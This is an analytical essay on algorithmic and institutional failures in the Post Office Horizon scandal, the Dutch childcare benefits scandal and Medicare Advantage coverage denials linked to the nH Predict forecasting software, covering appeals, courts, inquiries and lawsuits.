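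Mr Justice Fraser gave judgment on Horizon in December 2019. He found that the original version, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust" and that its bugs had created false shortfalls. Its replacement was only slightly better at first, but the version in use from 2017 was relatively robust. The Post Office's claims of reliability were therefore more accurate for the software it was then running than for the software behind the convictions. The judge compared its insistence that the old system was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. He also sent papers to the Director of Public Prosecutions because he was concerned about evidence Fujitsu employees had given in earlier trials.

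He had access to the evidence, no stake in the answer and the power to make findings that bound the Post Office. But few people could have paid for such a case. The Post Office spent more than £100 million fighting it, and the two sides settled days before the judgment. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* puts the settlement at £58 million, most of which went on legal fees.

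A civil judge could not quash convictions, so each convicted person still had to appeal, and by January 2024 the courts had overturned fewer than 100 convictions. That month a television drama about Bates turned the scandal into a national political issue. In May, because the appeals were taking so long, Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute, with some exceptions, and Scotland passed its own law. Parliament left out the benefits department's cases, which officials were still reviewing in July 2026.

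### Why past convictions made error costly to admit

Ismay's warning about the Court of Appeal points to a general problem. Suppose an organisation has used faulty software to convict n people, putting each conviction right will cost it L, and fixing the software will save it F in future. Considering only its own money, it gains by admitting the fault if

F > n × L

If, for illustration, F is £10 million and L is £100,000, admission is the less expensive choice until there are 100 convictions. At fifty convictions a year, the Post Office would have passed that point after two years. Each conviction makes a review more valuable to the people convicted, but also gives the organisation more to lose from it.

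An organisation may still do better to admit the fault if the truth is likely to come out. Waiting until 500 convictions have become 1,000 doubles the bill, so even in purely financial terms, silence is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is below about one half. The Post Office's silence turned out to be extremely expensive, but the bill fell mainly on taxpayers, not on the managers who chose silence in 2010.

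Managers can decide against a review without believing that the software is faulty. If Ismay was sincere, he thought a review would almost certainly clear Horizon, so it would bring little benefit and would certainly halt prosecutions. His confidence rested partly on convictions that courts had reached without testing Horizon. The duty to disclose evidence exists to protect defendants, but it gave the Post Office a reason to avoid producing evidence that it would have to disclose. English law also requires criminal investigators to follow reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect, but nobody enforced this duty against the Post Office.

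The problem has outlasted Horizon's defenders. In 2026 the Post Office opposed appeals by people convicted while using Capture, an earlier accounting program. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, explains in Flinders's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the law allowed it only to concede or oppose. He said it was unclear how far the prosecutions had relied on Capture, and that other evidence might support the convictions. That may be true of particular cases, and conceding a sound conviction would be wrong too. But the Criminal Cases Review Commission, the independent body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice, had already sent the cases to the Court of Appeal. The chair of the government's compensation advisory board called the Post Office's conflict of interest "blatant" and said the court could arrange independent help if it needed any. Independent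 help would be a better way to test Railton's argument.

### The inquiry, convictions and redress

The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, has had access that earlier reviewers lacked. It held 226 days of hearings, heard 298 witnesses in person and disclosed more than two million pages of documents to participants (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, covered the harm and the compensation. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, reports that the inquiry found some senior and junior employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, but the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

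Williams put the number of people wrongly prosecuted and convicted across the United Kingdom at about 1,000. The figure of 700 often reported in the press generally covers only the Post Office's own prosecutions. Another 50 to 60 people were prosecuted but not convicted. About 236 people went to prison. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they went through.

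Many more people lost money or their branches without facing a court, and about 10,000 were eligible for compensation. According to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, the authorities had paid more than £1.2 billion to 9,100 people by late 2025, an average of about £132,000 each. The Post Office ran one of the main schemes itself, so it was again judging claims about its own conduct. Williams criticised its "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" to making offers and recommended that claimants receive what a civil court would award. The Department for Business and Trade replied to that recommendation in its *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025), and has since agreed a definition of fair redress with the Post Office.

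Williams has yet to publish his findings on who was responsible. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) attributes much of the delay to the letters that give people a chance to answer criticism before publication. According to UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, which summarises a BBC story, the report is expected in early 2027. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that at the end of November 2026 the police were concentrating on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. The police had said earlier in the year that with enough investigators they could have files ready for charging decisions by late 2027 or early 2028.

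## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: courts that followed their earlier rulings

Dutch parents who had to repay childcare benefit could appeal to judges who, unlike the Post Office's managers, had no stake in the outcome. But from 2011 to 2019 the highest court for these appeals, the Council of State (Raad van State), accepted the tax authority's rule that a parent who could not prove part of her childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. The court first accepted this rule before the tax authority began using an algorithm to choose which applications to check, and it never examined the algorithm. Accounts of the scandal often merge the rule and the algorithm.

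The benefit covers part of a working parent's childcare costs. In 2019, parents themselves paid an average of €1,800 out of €6,500, according to *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the Raad van State's study of its own conduct as a court. The tax authority's benefits office pays in advance and checks afterwards, but between 2005 and 2009 it mostly paid without checking. When it began checking more systematically, it demanded money back for several years at once, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

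### How the benefits office chose families to check

The benefits office introduced its risk model in 2013, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications and regularly updated it with new ones. The model compared each application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance from the family's home to the childcare, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. An employee said that staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. The office itself said that staff checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8 and some scoring below it.

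One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The office's director said that not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high one by itself. Nationality matters to entitlement because foreigners must be living in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory and a breach of data protection law. The office had already removed the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. Nextens, a Dutch tax publication, reports that the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

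Officials who checked a selected application could not see which indicators had raised its score. This had the benefit that they could not be influenced by knowing that nationality had counted against a parent. But they still knew that the system had flagged the application as suspicious, and they could not tell whether the reason was a good one. During the check, the office could withhold the new payment, and it usually asked the parent for documents. If the official approved the application, the parent received the arrears with the first payment.

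Staff also chose families for checks without using the model. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to look for organised fraud, often by childcare agencies. During one of the team's investigations, into parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven, the benefits office abruptly stopped payments to 232 families. In two other investigations, staff requested the details of all applicants of a particular nationality.

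### What the model did and did not cause

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) made the risk model widely known. Amnesty said in a press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), that racial profiling was part of the model's design and led the tax authority to falsely accuse tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Amnesty was more careful in its question-and-answer document, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), which calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

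The more careful version fits the dates better. The Council of State accepted the repayment rule in 2011, two years before the model came into use, in cases about benefits that parents had received years earlier. The model and the rule affected different parts of what a parent could expect to lose:

expected repayment = chance of a check × chance of a gap in the records × amount reclaimed

The model influenced which parents were checked and made a check more likely for those who were not Dutch. The benefit rules determined how much a parent had to repay. A selected parent with complete records would usually get her money late, while a parent the model never selected could still lose a whole year's benefit after a later check. Removing nationality from the model made selection fairer but did not reduce what anyone had to repay.

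### The all-or-nothing rule

The law required parents to account for their childcare costs but did not specify what should happen if they could account for only some of them. The benefits office decided that these parents were entitled to nothing. In one case the Council of State decided in October 2019, the parents had received the same amount two years in a row.

| | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
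| Benefit received | €15,937 | €15,937 |
| Amount the parents could not account for | €2,174 | €8,016 |
| Repayment under the all-or-nothing rule | €15,937 | €15,937 |
| Repayment in proportion to the gap | about €2,174 | about €8,016 |

The benefits office defended the rule as a deterrent. It argued that because it could check so few parents, they would have no financial reason to pay their contribution if it reclaimed only the unpaid amount. Abuse did occur, including by dishonest childminding agencies that claimed benefits in parents' names. But the rule was a weak deterrent if few people were caught. On the 2019 averages, a parent who skipped the €1,800 contribution risked losing a benefit of €4,700, so she would gain on average unless her chance of being caught was above 38%. The rule also imposed the same penalty on parents who had paid but lost the receipt.

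### Objections and appeals

A parent first had to file an objection with the benefits office itself, for internal review. She could then appeal to a district court and finally to the Council of State (Raad van State). The benefits office rarely held a hearing on an objection, and the Council of State found that it made too little use of the objection stage to correct mistakes or reconsider the facts of each case.

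The Council's first rulings on the rule, in 2011 and 2012, concerned parents who could prove no payments or almost none. In one case they could account for only €1,600 of €60,000. Full repayment was reasonable in such cases, and a proportionate rule would have had much the same result. But the Council had interpreted the law as requiring full repayment whether the unproven amount was large or small. From December 2012 it applied this interpretation to parents who had proved most of their costs but not their own contribution, and later to parents who had proved everything except part of that contribution. In one much-cited case, a parent who could not account for €190 had to repay thousands of euros.

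District judges also remembered the early cases as easy. In a study by the district courts, many said they had seen little reason to doubt the benefits office, because parents often had neither proof of payment nor the required contract. District courts generally followed the Council, which could overturn their decisions on appeal. The Rotterdam court was an exception. It applied a proportionate rule and wrote to the Council to explain its objections. Judges from both levels discussed these objections in February 2014. The Council kept its interpretation and did not answer the letter or address Rotterdam's arguments in its rulings.

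### Precedent as path dependence

Courts follow their earlier rulings so that parents with the same facts get the same answer and an agency with hundreds of thousands of claimants knows what the law requires. But precedent also makes a first ruling hard to correct, particularly when it comes from unrepresentative cases. The Council received only 24 childcare benefit cases between 2008 and 2010. It then set the rule in cases with very large gaps in the evidence, and the typical gap shrank over the following years.

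Between 2008 and 2020 the Council gave 1,591 rulings on childcare benefit, about 1,000 of them on decisions to reduce a parent's benefit to zero. More than sixty judges took part, but their rulings were not all independent reviews, because judges who applied the existing interpretation did not re-examine it. If it was wrong, they were likely to repeat the benefits office's mistake in every case it covered, however carefully they checked the receipts.

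The Council's judges debated the rule intensively in 2014 and 2016. Raad van State describes them as stuck in a legal *fuik* (fish trap) of their own making, because their reading of the legislation left no room for the principle that a decision's harm must be proportionate to its purpose. For Raad van State's *Rapport werkgroep rechterlijke oordeelsvorming*, a separate working group studied how the judges had reached their decisions. Some judges and staff lawyers recalled that colleagues put great weight on consistency and that it was hard to voice dissatisfaction with the outcome of a particular case.

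The Council softened the rule's effects instead. In 2016 it barred the benefits office from reclaiming money from more than five years back or over rounding differences. From 2015 it also encouraged settlements, which ended about a hundred cases. The settlements helped the parents involved but probably delayed a general solution, since each one removed a case in which the judges would have had to confront the rule. The Council kept no register of settlements and did not tell the district courts about them, so a district judge could keep applying the strict rule without knowing that the Council often avoided it.

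Some appeals succeeded. On 8 March 2017, the Council held that the benefits office had acted carelessly and broken its own rules on suspending payments in the Eindhoven investigation. The parents had lost at both earlier stages, and few of the 232 families had taken their cases that far. Sandra Palmen pointed out the rulings to the tax authority in an internal memo, but the accounting firm PwC later found that the authority had done nothing with it. As with Carney's ruling against Robodebt, the Council's decision did not lead to a system-wide correction.

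### The rulings of October 2019

On 23 October 2019 the Council abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in two judgments. It held that the benefits office must weigh proportionality both when it decides a parent's entitlement and when it reclaims money. The Council explained that the many similar cases had gradually shown how badly families were affected. It also cited work by the National Ombudsman and a government advisory council.

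The judges reinterpreted the relevant provisions, which Parliament had not changed. They also allowed parents who had lost under the old interpretation to ask the benefits office to reconsider, a remedy that courts do not always offer when they change an interpretation. Parliament later added hardship provisions to the law. Aarrass, Eleveld and colleagues, in *De ontwikkeling van het evenredigheidsbeginsel in Nederland sinds de toeslagenaffaire*, credit the rulings with returning proportionality to the centre of Dutch debate about the state and the citizen.

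### What the judges said about themselves

In 2021 the Council concluded that it could and should have changed course earlier, and apologised. One reason it gave for the delay was misplaced trust in the benefits office. When judges asked at hearings what repayment would mean for a family, officials replied that parents could pay in 24 monthly instalments according to their means, and that the office would not collect the rest unless the parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. This reassured the judges, who did not know that the office ignored some of a family's other debts when calculating what it could afford. Disputes about debt collection went to the civil courts, so the administrative judges rarely saw what happened after their rulings.

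Judges could not see the risk model either. Parents did not complain about risk profiling in these appeals, and could hardly have done so, because even the officials handling their files did not know why the model had selected them. Even a fully independent judge would therefore have had little chance of correcting how the benefits office chose people to check. The data protection authority also had trouble, although it could demand documents and inspect the systems. In 2017 the tax authority told it that nationality was not a selection criterion. The director of the benefits office did not admit until 2019 that the earlier answers had been wrong or incomplete.

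The Council now wants its judges to question an agency's information more critically, to investigate facts themselves when the parties are unequal, and to decide case by case until they have seen enough different cases to set a general rule. Deciding case by case is the most direct remedy for what happened in 2011, but it leaves litigants with less certainty until there is a general rule.

### How much room the law left

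The courts' defenders argue that parliament had chosen to be severe. The government rejected advice from the Council of State's advisory division to include a hardship clause in the benefits law, and parliament voted down amendments that would have added one. Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the constitution, and under the prevailing doctrine they cannot apply proportionality where an act leaves no room for it. After a gang used people from Bulgaria to claim benefits fraudulently, members of parliament repeatedly pressed ministers to be stricter. In 2014 parliament rejected a proposal to investigate how harsh the recoveries were.

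This history explains the first rulings better than it explains those of the next eight years. In 2019 the Council read the same provisions as allowing proportionality, and the Rotterdam court had done so by early 2014. Most legal scholars think the Council's old interpretation was wrong, but a minority accept it, and few had criticised it before October 2019. The law seems to have permitted a strict reading but not clearly required one.

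A parliamentary inquiry took the harsher view in December 2020 that the highest administrative court should have set the strict law aside by applying general principles of good administration. Van Ettekoven (2021), who chaired the Council's judicial division, replied that it was decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to pass legal judgement on the court. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A second, broader inquiry found in 2024 that parliament, the administration and the courts had all failed to protect people. It also criticised legislation that treated small mistakes as fraud.

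Parents whom the government recognises as victims receive at least €30,000 and can claim more for further losses. The government has repeatedly widened the scheme and was still handling claims in 2026. The advisory division of the Raad van State reviewed one extension and warned that this broad and generous approach created more inconsistencies between groups. It also questioned whether officials could carry it out without further delays.

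### Algorithm registers and the caseworker's final say

Dutch public bodies now list many of their algorithms in public registers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined one city's entry for Avola, software that applies the legal rules on welfare eligibility. The city states there that Avola makes no decisions automatically and that a caseworker makes the final decision.

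The researchers worked with eight people from the city, an ombudsman's office and civil society groups. One participant pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers may be short of time, and quality-assurance staff check whether they have justified any departure from Avola's recommendation. Agreeing with the recommendation is easier if it needs no justification. A complaint about a decision may not go to a new reviewer, because the city passes it to the caseworker responsible for the file.

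de Troya and colleagues built scenarios in which this arrangement fails, for example when Avola uses out-of-date personal data and the caseworker does not notice. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence that the city had violated anyone's rights. But the city did not track Avola's error rate. Asked about error measures in its own impact assessment, it answered that errors happen but are too marginal to put a number on. The city could test that belief, and its description of the caseworker's role, by having staff decide a random sample of applications without seeing Avola's recommendation and then comparing the results.

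## Medicare coverage denials: appeals that succeed but are seldom made

Dutch parents lost their appeals for years because judges followed their own earlier rulings. By contrast, Americans who appeal a Medicare insurer's refusal to pay for a nursing facility stay nearly always win, usually in the insurer's own internal review. But most people never appeal, so most refusals stand.

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and doctors directly. Just over half of those eligible have instead chosen Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum for each member. The insurer must cover nearly everything that traditional Medicare covers, but it makes more money when members use less care. It can also require prior authorisation, meaning that a doctor must get its permission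 before treating the patient. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), Medicare Advantage insurers received more than 46 million such requests in 2022 and refused about 7.4% of them in whole or in part.

The fiercest disputes are over post-acute care, which patients receive after leaving hospital. In 2022 traditional Medicare paid an average of about $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility and about $1,907 for 30 days of home visits. Insurers negotiate their own prices, but they probably save a lot when a patient goes home instead of to a facility. Going home can be good for the patient too. Some studies found that Medicare Advantage members used less post-acute care than people in traditional Medicare and did as well or better.

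### How a forecast can become a rule

The company naviHealth manages post-acute care for several insurers. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long she will need care. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, acquired naviHealth in 2020. It renamed the company Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

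Senate investigators obtained a naviHealth document about a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019. The document appears to forecast a stay of 16.6 days, based on "similar patients". The patient's lawyer said naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day.

A forecast like this can be accurate on average but wrong for an individual patient. If similar patients needed 16.6 days on average, some may have gone home after ten days and others after thirty. The figure helps a facility plan a discharge, but somebody still has to examine the patient to find out whether she can manage at home.

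The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that UnitedHealth had pushed employees to follow the algorithm. The article *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that internal naviHealth documents called for staff in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the projected days. It adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

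Suppose the target applied to a care coordinator's patients as a group, and she had twenty patients with forecasts of 16.6 days each. The forecasts add up to 332 days, and the target would let her exceed that total by just over three days. If one patient caught an infection and needed an extra week, she would have to get other patients out early or miss her target. She would have reason to treat each patient's forecast as a limit, even if her managers never told her to. If naviHealth then added the shortened stays to its database, later forecasts would look more accurate than they were.

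UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool that helps patients and care teams plan. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) can approve care but cannot refuse it. A coordinator who can't tell whether care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 doctors, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides.

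Both accounts could be true. Doctors may make every refusal while a target influences which cases the coordinators send them, and when. In HMRC's Child Benefit scheme, staff similarly decided each suspension after a data match had picked the family. Measuring the forecast's effect would require comparing the doctors' decisions for similar patients with different forecasts, and UnitedHealth has not published such a comparison.

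### Rising refusals at UnitedHealthcare

The Senate report, by the subcommittee's Democratic majority staff, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022. For nursing facilities, the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%.

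Stricter Medicare rules do not explain the rise. The admission criteria stayed much the same except during the pandemic, when the government temporarily relaxed some of them. The investigators also found no sign that UnitedHealthcare's members had become healthier.

UnitedHealthcare was automating parts of its review process in the same years. In early 2021 it tested a model that sorted requested procedures into those it could approve automatically and those that staff should review, based partly on how often the company already refused each procedure. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the test led to "faster handle times" and more refusals, which the minutes attributed to staff finding evidence for refusal that the original review had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later.

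That explanation may be correct. Software that finds a relevant page in a long medical file can help a reviewer refuse a request that should not be approved. But it can also draw the reviewer's attention to reasons for refusal and away from evidence for approval. In experiments, clinicians have often followed wrong advice from a machine. Refusals would rise in both cases. An independent doctor could have checked which was happening by deciding a sample of the same requests without the software. The minutes do not mention such a check or suggest that the model itself refused anyone.

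A company presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator completing nH Predict to determine the best place for a patient to go after hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the slide was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided on admissions to nursing facilities. The investigators also noted that the number of home-care requests the company handled more than quadrupled from the year before in naviHealth's first full year of managing its post-acute care. UnitedHealthcare attributed this to an expansion of its home-care business, new authorisation requirements and patients' preference for staying at home after the pandemic. The investigators could not tell how many of the patients requesting home care had first asked for a nursing facility.

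Not all refusals can be blamed on nH Predict, because UnitedHealthcare evidently also refuses a great deal of care without it. In June 2024 the company refused 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, while 16 smaller insurers refused an average of 41%, according to a letter to UnitedHealthcare by two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). Evidence that a federal court accepted in March 2026 indicates that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those hospitals.

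CVS's documents make the financial motive clearer. CVS calculated that refusing prior authorisation for inpatient facilities had saved it more than $660 million in 2018. It later tested a model built to maximise approvals and found that the model approved too many requests that CVS thought should be refused. In 2022 it put off a plan to require fewer authorisations because the change would have reduced its savings too much. Saving money on unnecessary treatment is a legitimate purpose of prior authorisation, and Medicare's regulations accept it, but the documents do not show how much of the refused care was unnecessary.

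### What a 95% overturn rate can prove

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), published in June by the inspector general of the US health department, covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to nursing facilities. These insurers had about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care. The insurers refused 12% of the requests. Patients or their doctors and facilities appealed against 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals.

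Out of 1,000 requests, the insurers refused 120. About 22 of the refusals led to an appeal, and the insurers reversed about 21 of those. The other 98 or so people did not appeal, and the figures do not show how many of them had a good case.

Let a be the share of refusals that people appeal, o the overturn rate, and u the unknown share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. If insurers decide the appeals correctly, then

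share of all refusals that were wrong = a × o + (1 − a) × u

The first part is 0.18 × 0.95, or about 17%. The rest depends on u.

| Assumed share of unappealed refusals that were wrong | Share of all refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 13% | 28% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 100% | 99% |

The true figure could lie anywhere from about 17% to about 99%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put it below 95%. The 13% in the table is the share of refusals that met Medicare's coverage rules in an earlier audit, for which the inspector general examined a sample from 2019. That audit included many kinds of care, so the figure for nursing facilities could be quite different. But its method was better for measuring mistakes, because the auditors chose the cases instead of waiting for patients to appeal.

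An insurer may reverse a refusal even when the first reviewer was careful. For example, the hospital may have left out a therapist's notes, and the insurer may have approved the stay as soon as it received them. The refusal was then reasonable given what was in the file, though the patient still needed the care. An insurer that often reverses refusals for this reason should ask for the missing notes before it refuses. The inspector general's summary does not separate reversals that followed new evidence from reversals on the original file.

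The inspector general thought the overturn rate was high enough to indicate that insurers had initially refused some patients medically necessary care. For other kinds of post-acute care, the American Hospital Association, citing a companion study, reports that insurers reversed 43% of appealed refusals for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term hospitals. The first decisions on nursing facilities, or the information insurers had when they made them, seem to have been unusually poor.

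Half of all requests for nursing facilities went to naviHealth, which refused 14% of them. Insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that were appealed. UnitedHealthcare itself reversed 99.7% of appealed refusals, according to the senators' letter. The 97% figure covers decisions about whether patients could enter a nursing facility at all, which UnitedHealth says nH Predict does not make, though people sometimes quote it as nH Predict's error rate. The lawsuit over nH Predict is mainly about how long insurers kept paying after patients had entered.

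A "90% error rate" is a widely shared figure from the lawsuit. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the complaint alleges a 90% overturn rate among the roughly 0.2% of patients who appealed. If those figures are right, appeals reversed fewer than two in every thousand refusals, and those reversals are almost no evidence of how many of the other refusals were wrong.

### Why reversals cost the insurer little

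As with Robodebt, too few people appealed for better reviewers to have made much difference. Even if insurers had reversed every appealed refusal, they would have reversed 18% of all refusals instead of 17%.

A reversal also costs an insurer little. The insurer pays for the stay, as it would have if it had approved the request, plus the cost of the review. Suppose an insurer refuses 100 stays at traditional Medicare's average prices, and each patient whose refusal stands has a month of home visits instead. If 17 refusals are reversed, the remaining 83 save the insurer about $1.06 million. The saving is the same whether those 83 refusals were right or wrong, so even an insurer that cares about the difference cannot detect it from its accounts.

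UnitedHealthcare looked for ways to reduce reversals. In December 2022, a working group discussed using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal. One member described the aim as making the correct decision early and avoiding an appeal. The following month, the group noted many appeals and a high overturn rate in post-acute care. It also discussed getting more complete clinical information at the start, which would help every patient. The documents show that the group explored using machine learning, but they do not show a finished system.

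The Senate staff suspected that UnitedHealthcare wanted to correct the refusals likely to be appealed rather than all its wrongful ones. If software had correctly identified the 17 patients in every 100 who, on the figures above, would appeal and win, the company could have approved them at once and spared them a delay. The one remaining appeal would have failed, so the overturn rate would have fallen from 95% to zero. A regulator who judged the company by that rate would have seen a large improvement, even though the 82 patients who would never have appealed were no better off.

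Having an outside doctor decide a random sample of unappealed refusals afresh would give a better measure. With 500 cases, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The inspector general instead recommended in 2026 that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, collect data on each request and address problems in the first reviews. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. Since January 2024, CMS has barred insurers from refusing post-acute care in a particular setting if the patient meets traditional Medicare's criteria for it. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for nursing facilities in June 2024 was 12.9%, slightly above its 2022 rate.

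### Who hears an appeal

The appeal route depends on whether care has begun.

| Stage | Insurer refuses care in advance | Insurer ends coverage of care under way |
|---|---|---|
| First | Internal review by the insurer | An outside quality organisation |
| Second | An outside reviewer that CMS hires | The same quality organisation again |
| Third | An administrative law judge | An administrative law judge |
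| Fourth | Medicare Appeals Council | Medicare Appeals Council |

People can then go to a federal court. At the internal stage, Medicare's rules say the reviewer must be someone who took no part in the first decision, and must be a doctor with suitable expertise if the dispute is about medical need. If the insurer upholds its refusal or misses the deadline, the case goes automatically to the outside reviewer, which has its own doctors. Unlike British benefit claimants, patients therefore don't have to start a second appeal. But somebody has to start the first one, when the patient may still be in a hospital bed.

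Employer health plans have stricter rules for internal reviewers than Medicare Advantage plans do. Under the federal regulation 29 CFR 2560.503-1, the reviewer must give no deference to the initial denial, and cannot be the person who made it or that person's subordinate. If the decision involved medical judgement, the reviewer must consult a health professional whom the plan did not consult the first time. The reviewer must also consider any new material the patient sends. Medicare Advantage's rules require a new reviewer but do not expressly forbid deference.

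The prohibition addresses one of the six conditions for independence, the standard of review, and the requirement for a different professional addresses another. Neither supplies information missing from the file, and both apply only to reviews within the plan. If the dispute later goes to court and the plan's documents give its administrator discretion, judges often defer to the plan's final decision.

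Insurers can also prepare the file with an appeal in mind. In 2019 Humana changed the templates its reviewers used to explain their decisions, and a senior doctor there wrote that some of the changes would improve the company's ability "to uphold a denial on appeal". Clearer reasons help patients and reviewers, but a refusal letter that lists only the evidence against admission gives the next reviewer a poor starting point, even if that reviewer is legally required not to defer to the denial.

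Medicare Advantage's high overturn rate for nursing facility denials suggests that its internal reviewers already disagree readily with first decisions. Banning deference to those decisions would therefore change little. A ban would matter more if the reviewers reversed only 15% of denials, as British officials did with Personal Independence Payment, and patients then won most of their external appeals.

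### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for his care for nearly a year until he died. His estate and other patients or their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that it used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and made employees follow rigid criteria under threat of dismissal. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that the company calls the allegations unfounded and says medical directors make the decisions.

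*Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) allowed part of the case to continue. At that stage Judge John Tunheim had to treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so he did not decide whether nH Predict had refused anyone care or whether its forecasts were inaccurate. He held that federal Medicare law barred most of the state-law claims. The claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealthcare had told members that its clinical staff and doctors would make decisions about their care.

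People must normally finish Medicare's appeal process before they sue. None of the plaintiffs had, and they alleged that finishing was practically impossible. They said that when a patient won an appeal, UnitedHealth soon issued another denial, and that if an appeal reached the late stages, UnitedHealth paid the claim, which ended the process. The judge excused the plaintiffs from this requirement, partly for this reason and partly because patients who lost coverage could suffer harm that later payment would not repair.

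If the allegation is true, UnitedHealth avoided final rulings by conceding individual cases. Australia's DHS did something similar when it recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt five days after she went to court. The two senators have asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients received another notice ending coverage after a successful appeal, and how soon. The answer would help test the allegation.

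In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce further documents about how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and what its internal AI Review Board did (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators, which could settle whether the reported 1% target existed and how managers enforced it. The order does not cover the software's source code, data or rules, so the plaintiffs may find it hard to test the forecasts themselves. The judge deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

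UnitedHealth's account of the software has become more detailed during the case. According to Tunheim's opinion, the company denied any use of nH Predict. A year later, the company's brief described how care coordinators use the software but still denied that it decides coverage.

The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth refused because of nH Predict since November 2019, including people who never appealed. In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), one of their theories of damages is that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the clinician review they had been promised. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the request came too late.

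Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. A verdict would address whether UnitedHealth broke its promise about who decides coverage, which is a narrower question than the public debate. UnitedHealth could have broken that promise even if nH Predict's forecasts were good, and keeping it would not rule out that the company's doctors wrongly refused thousands of people.

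### WISeR: prior authorisation in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has seldom required prior authorisation. In January 2026 CMS began a pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, which requires it for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. These include steroid injections in the spine, electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Six private companies review the requests with the help of AI. A doctor can skip the request and treat the patient, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

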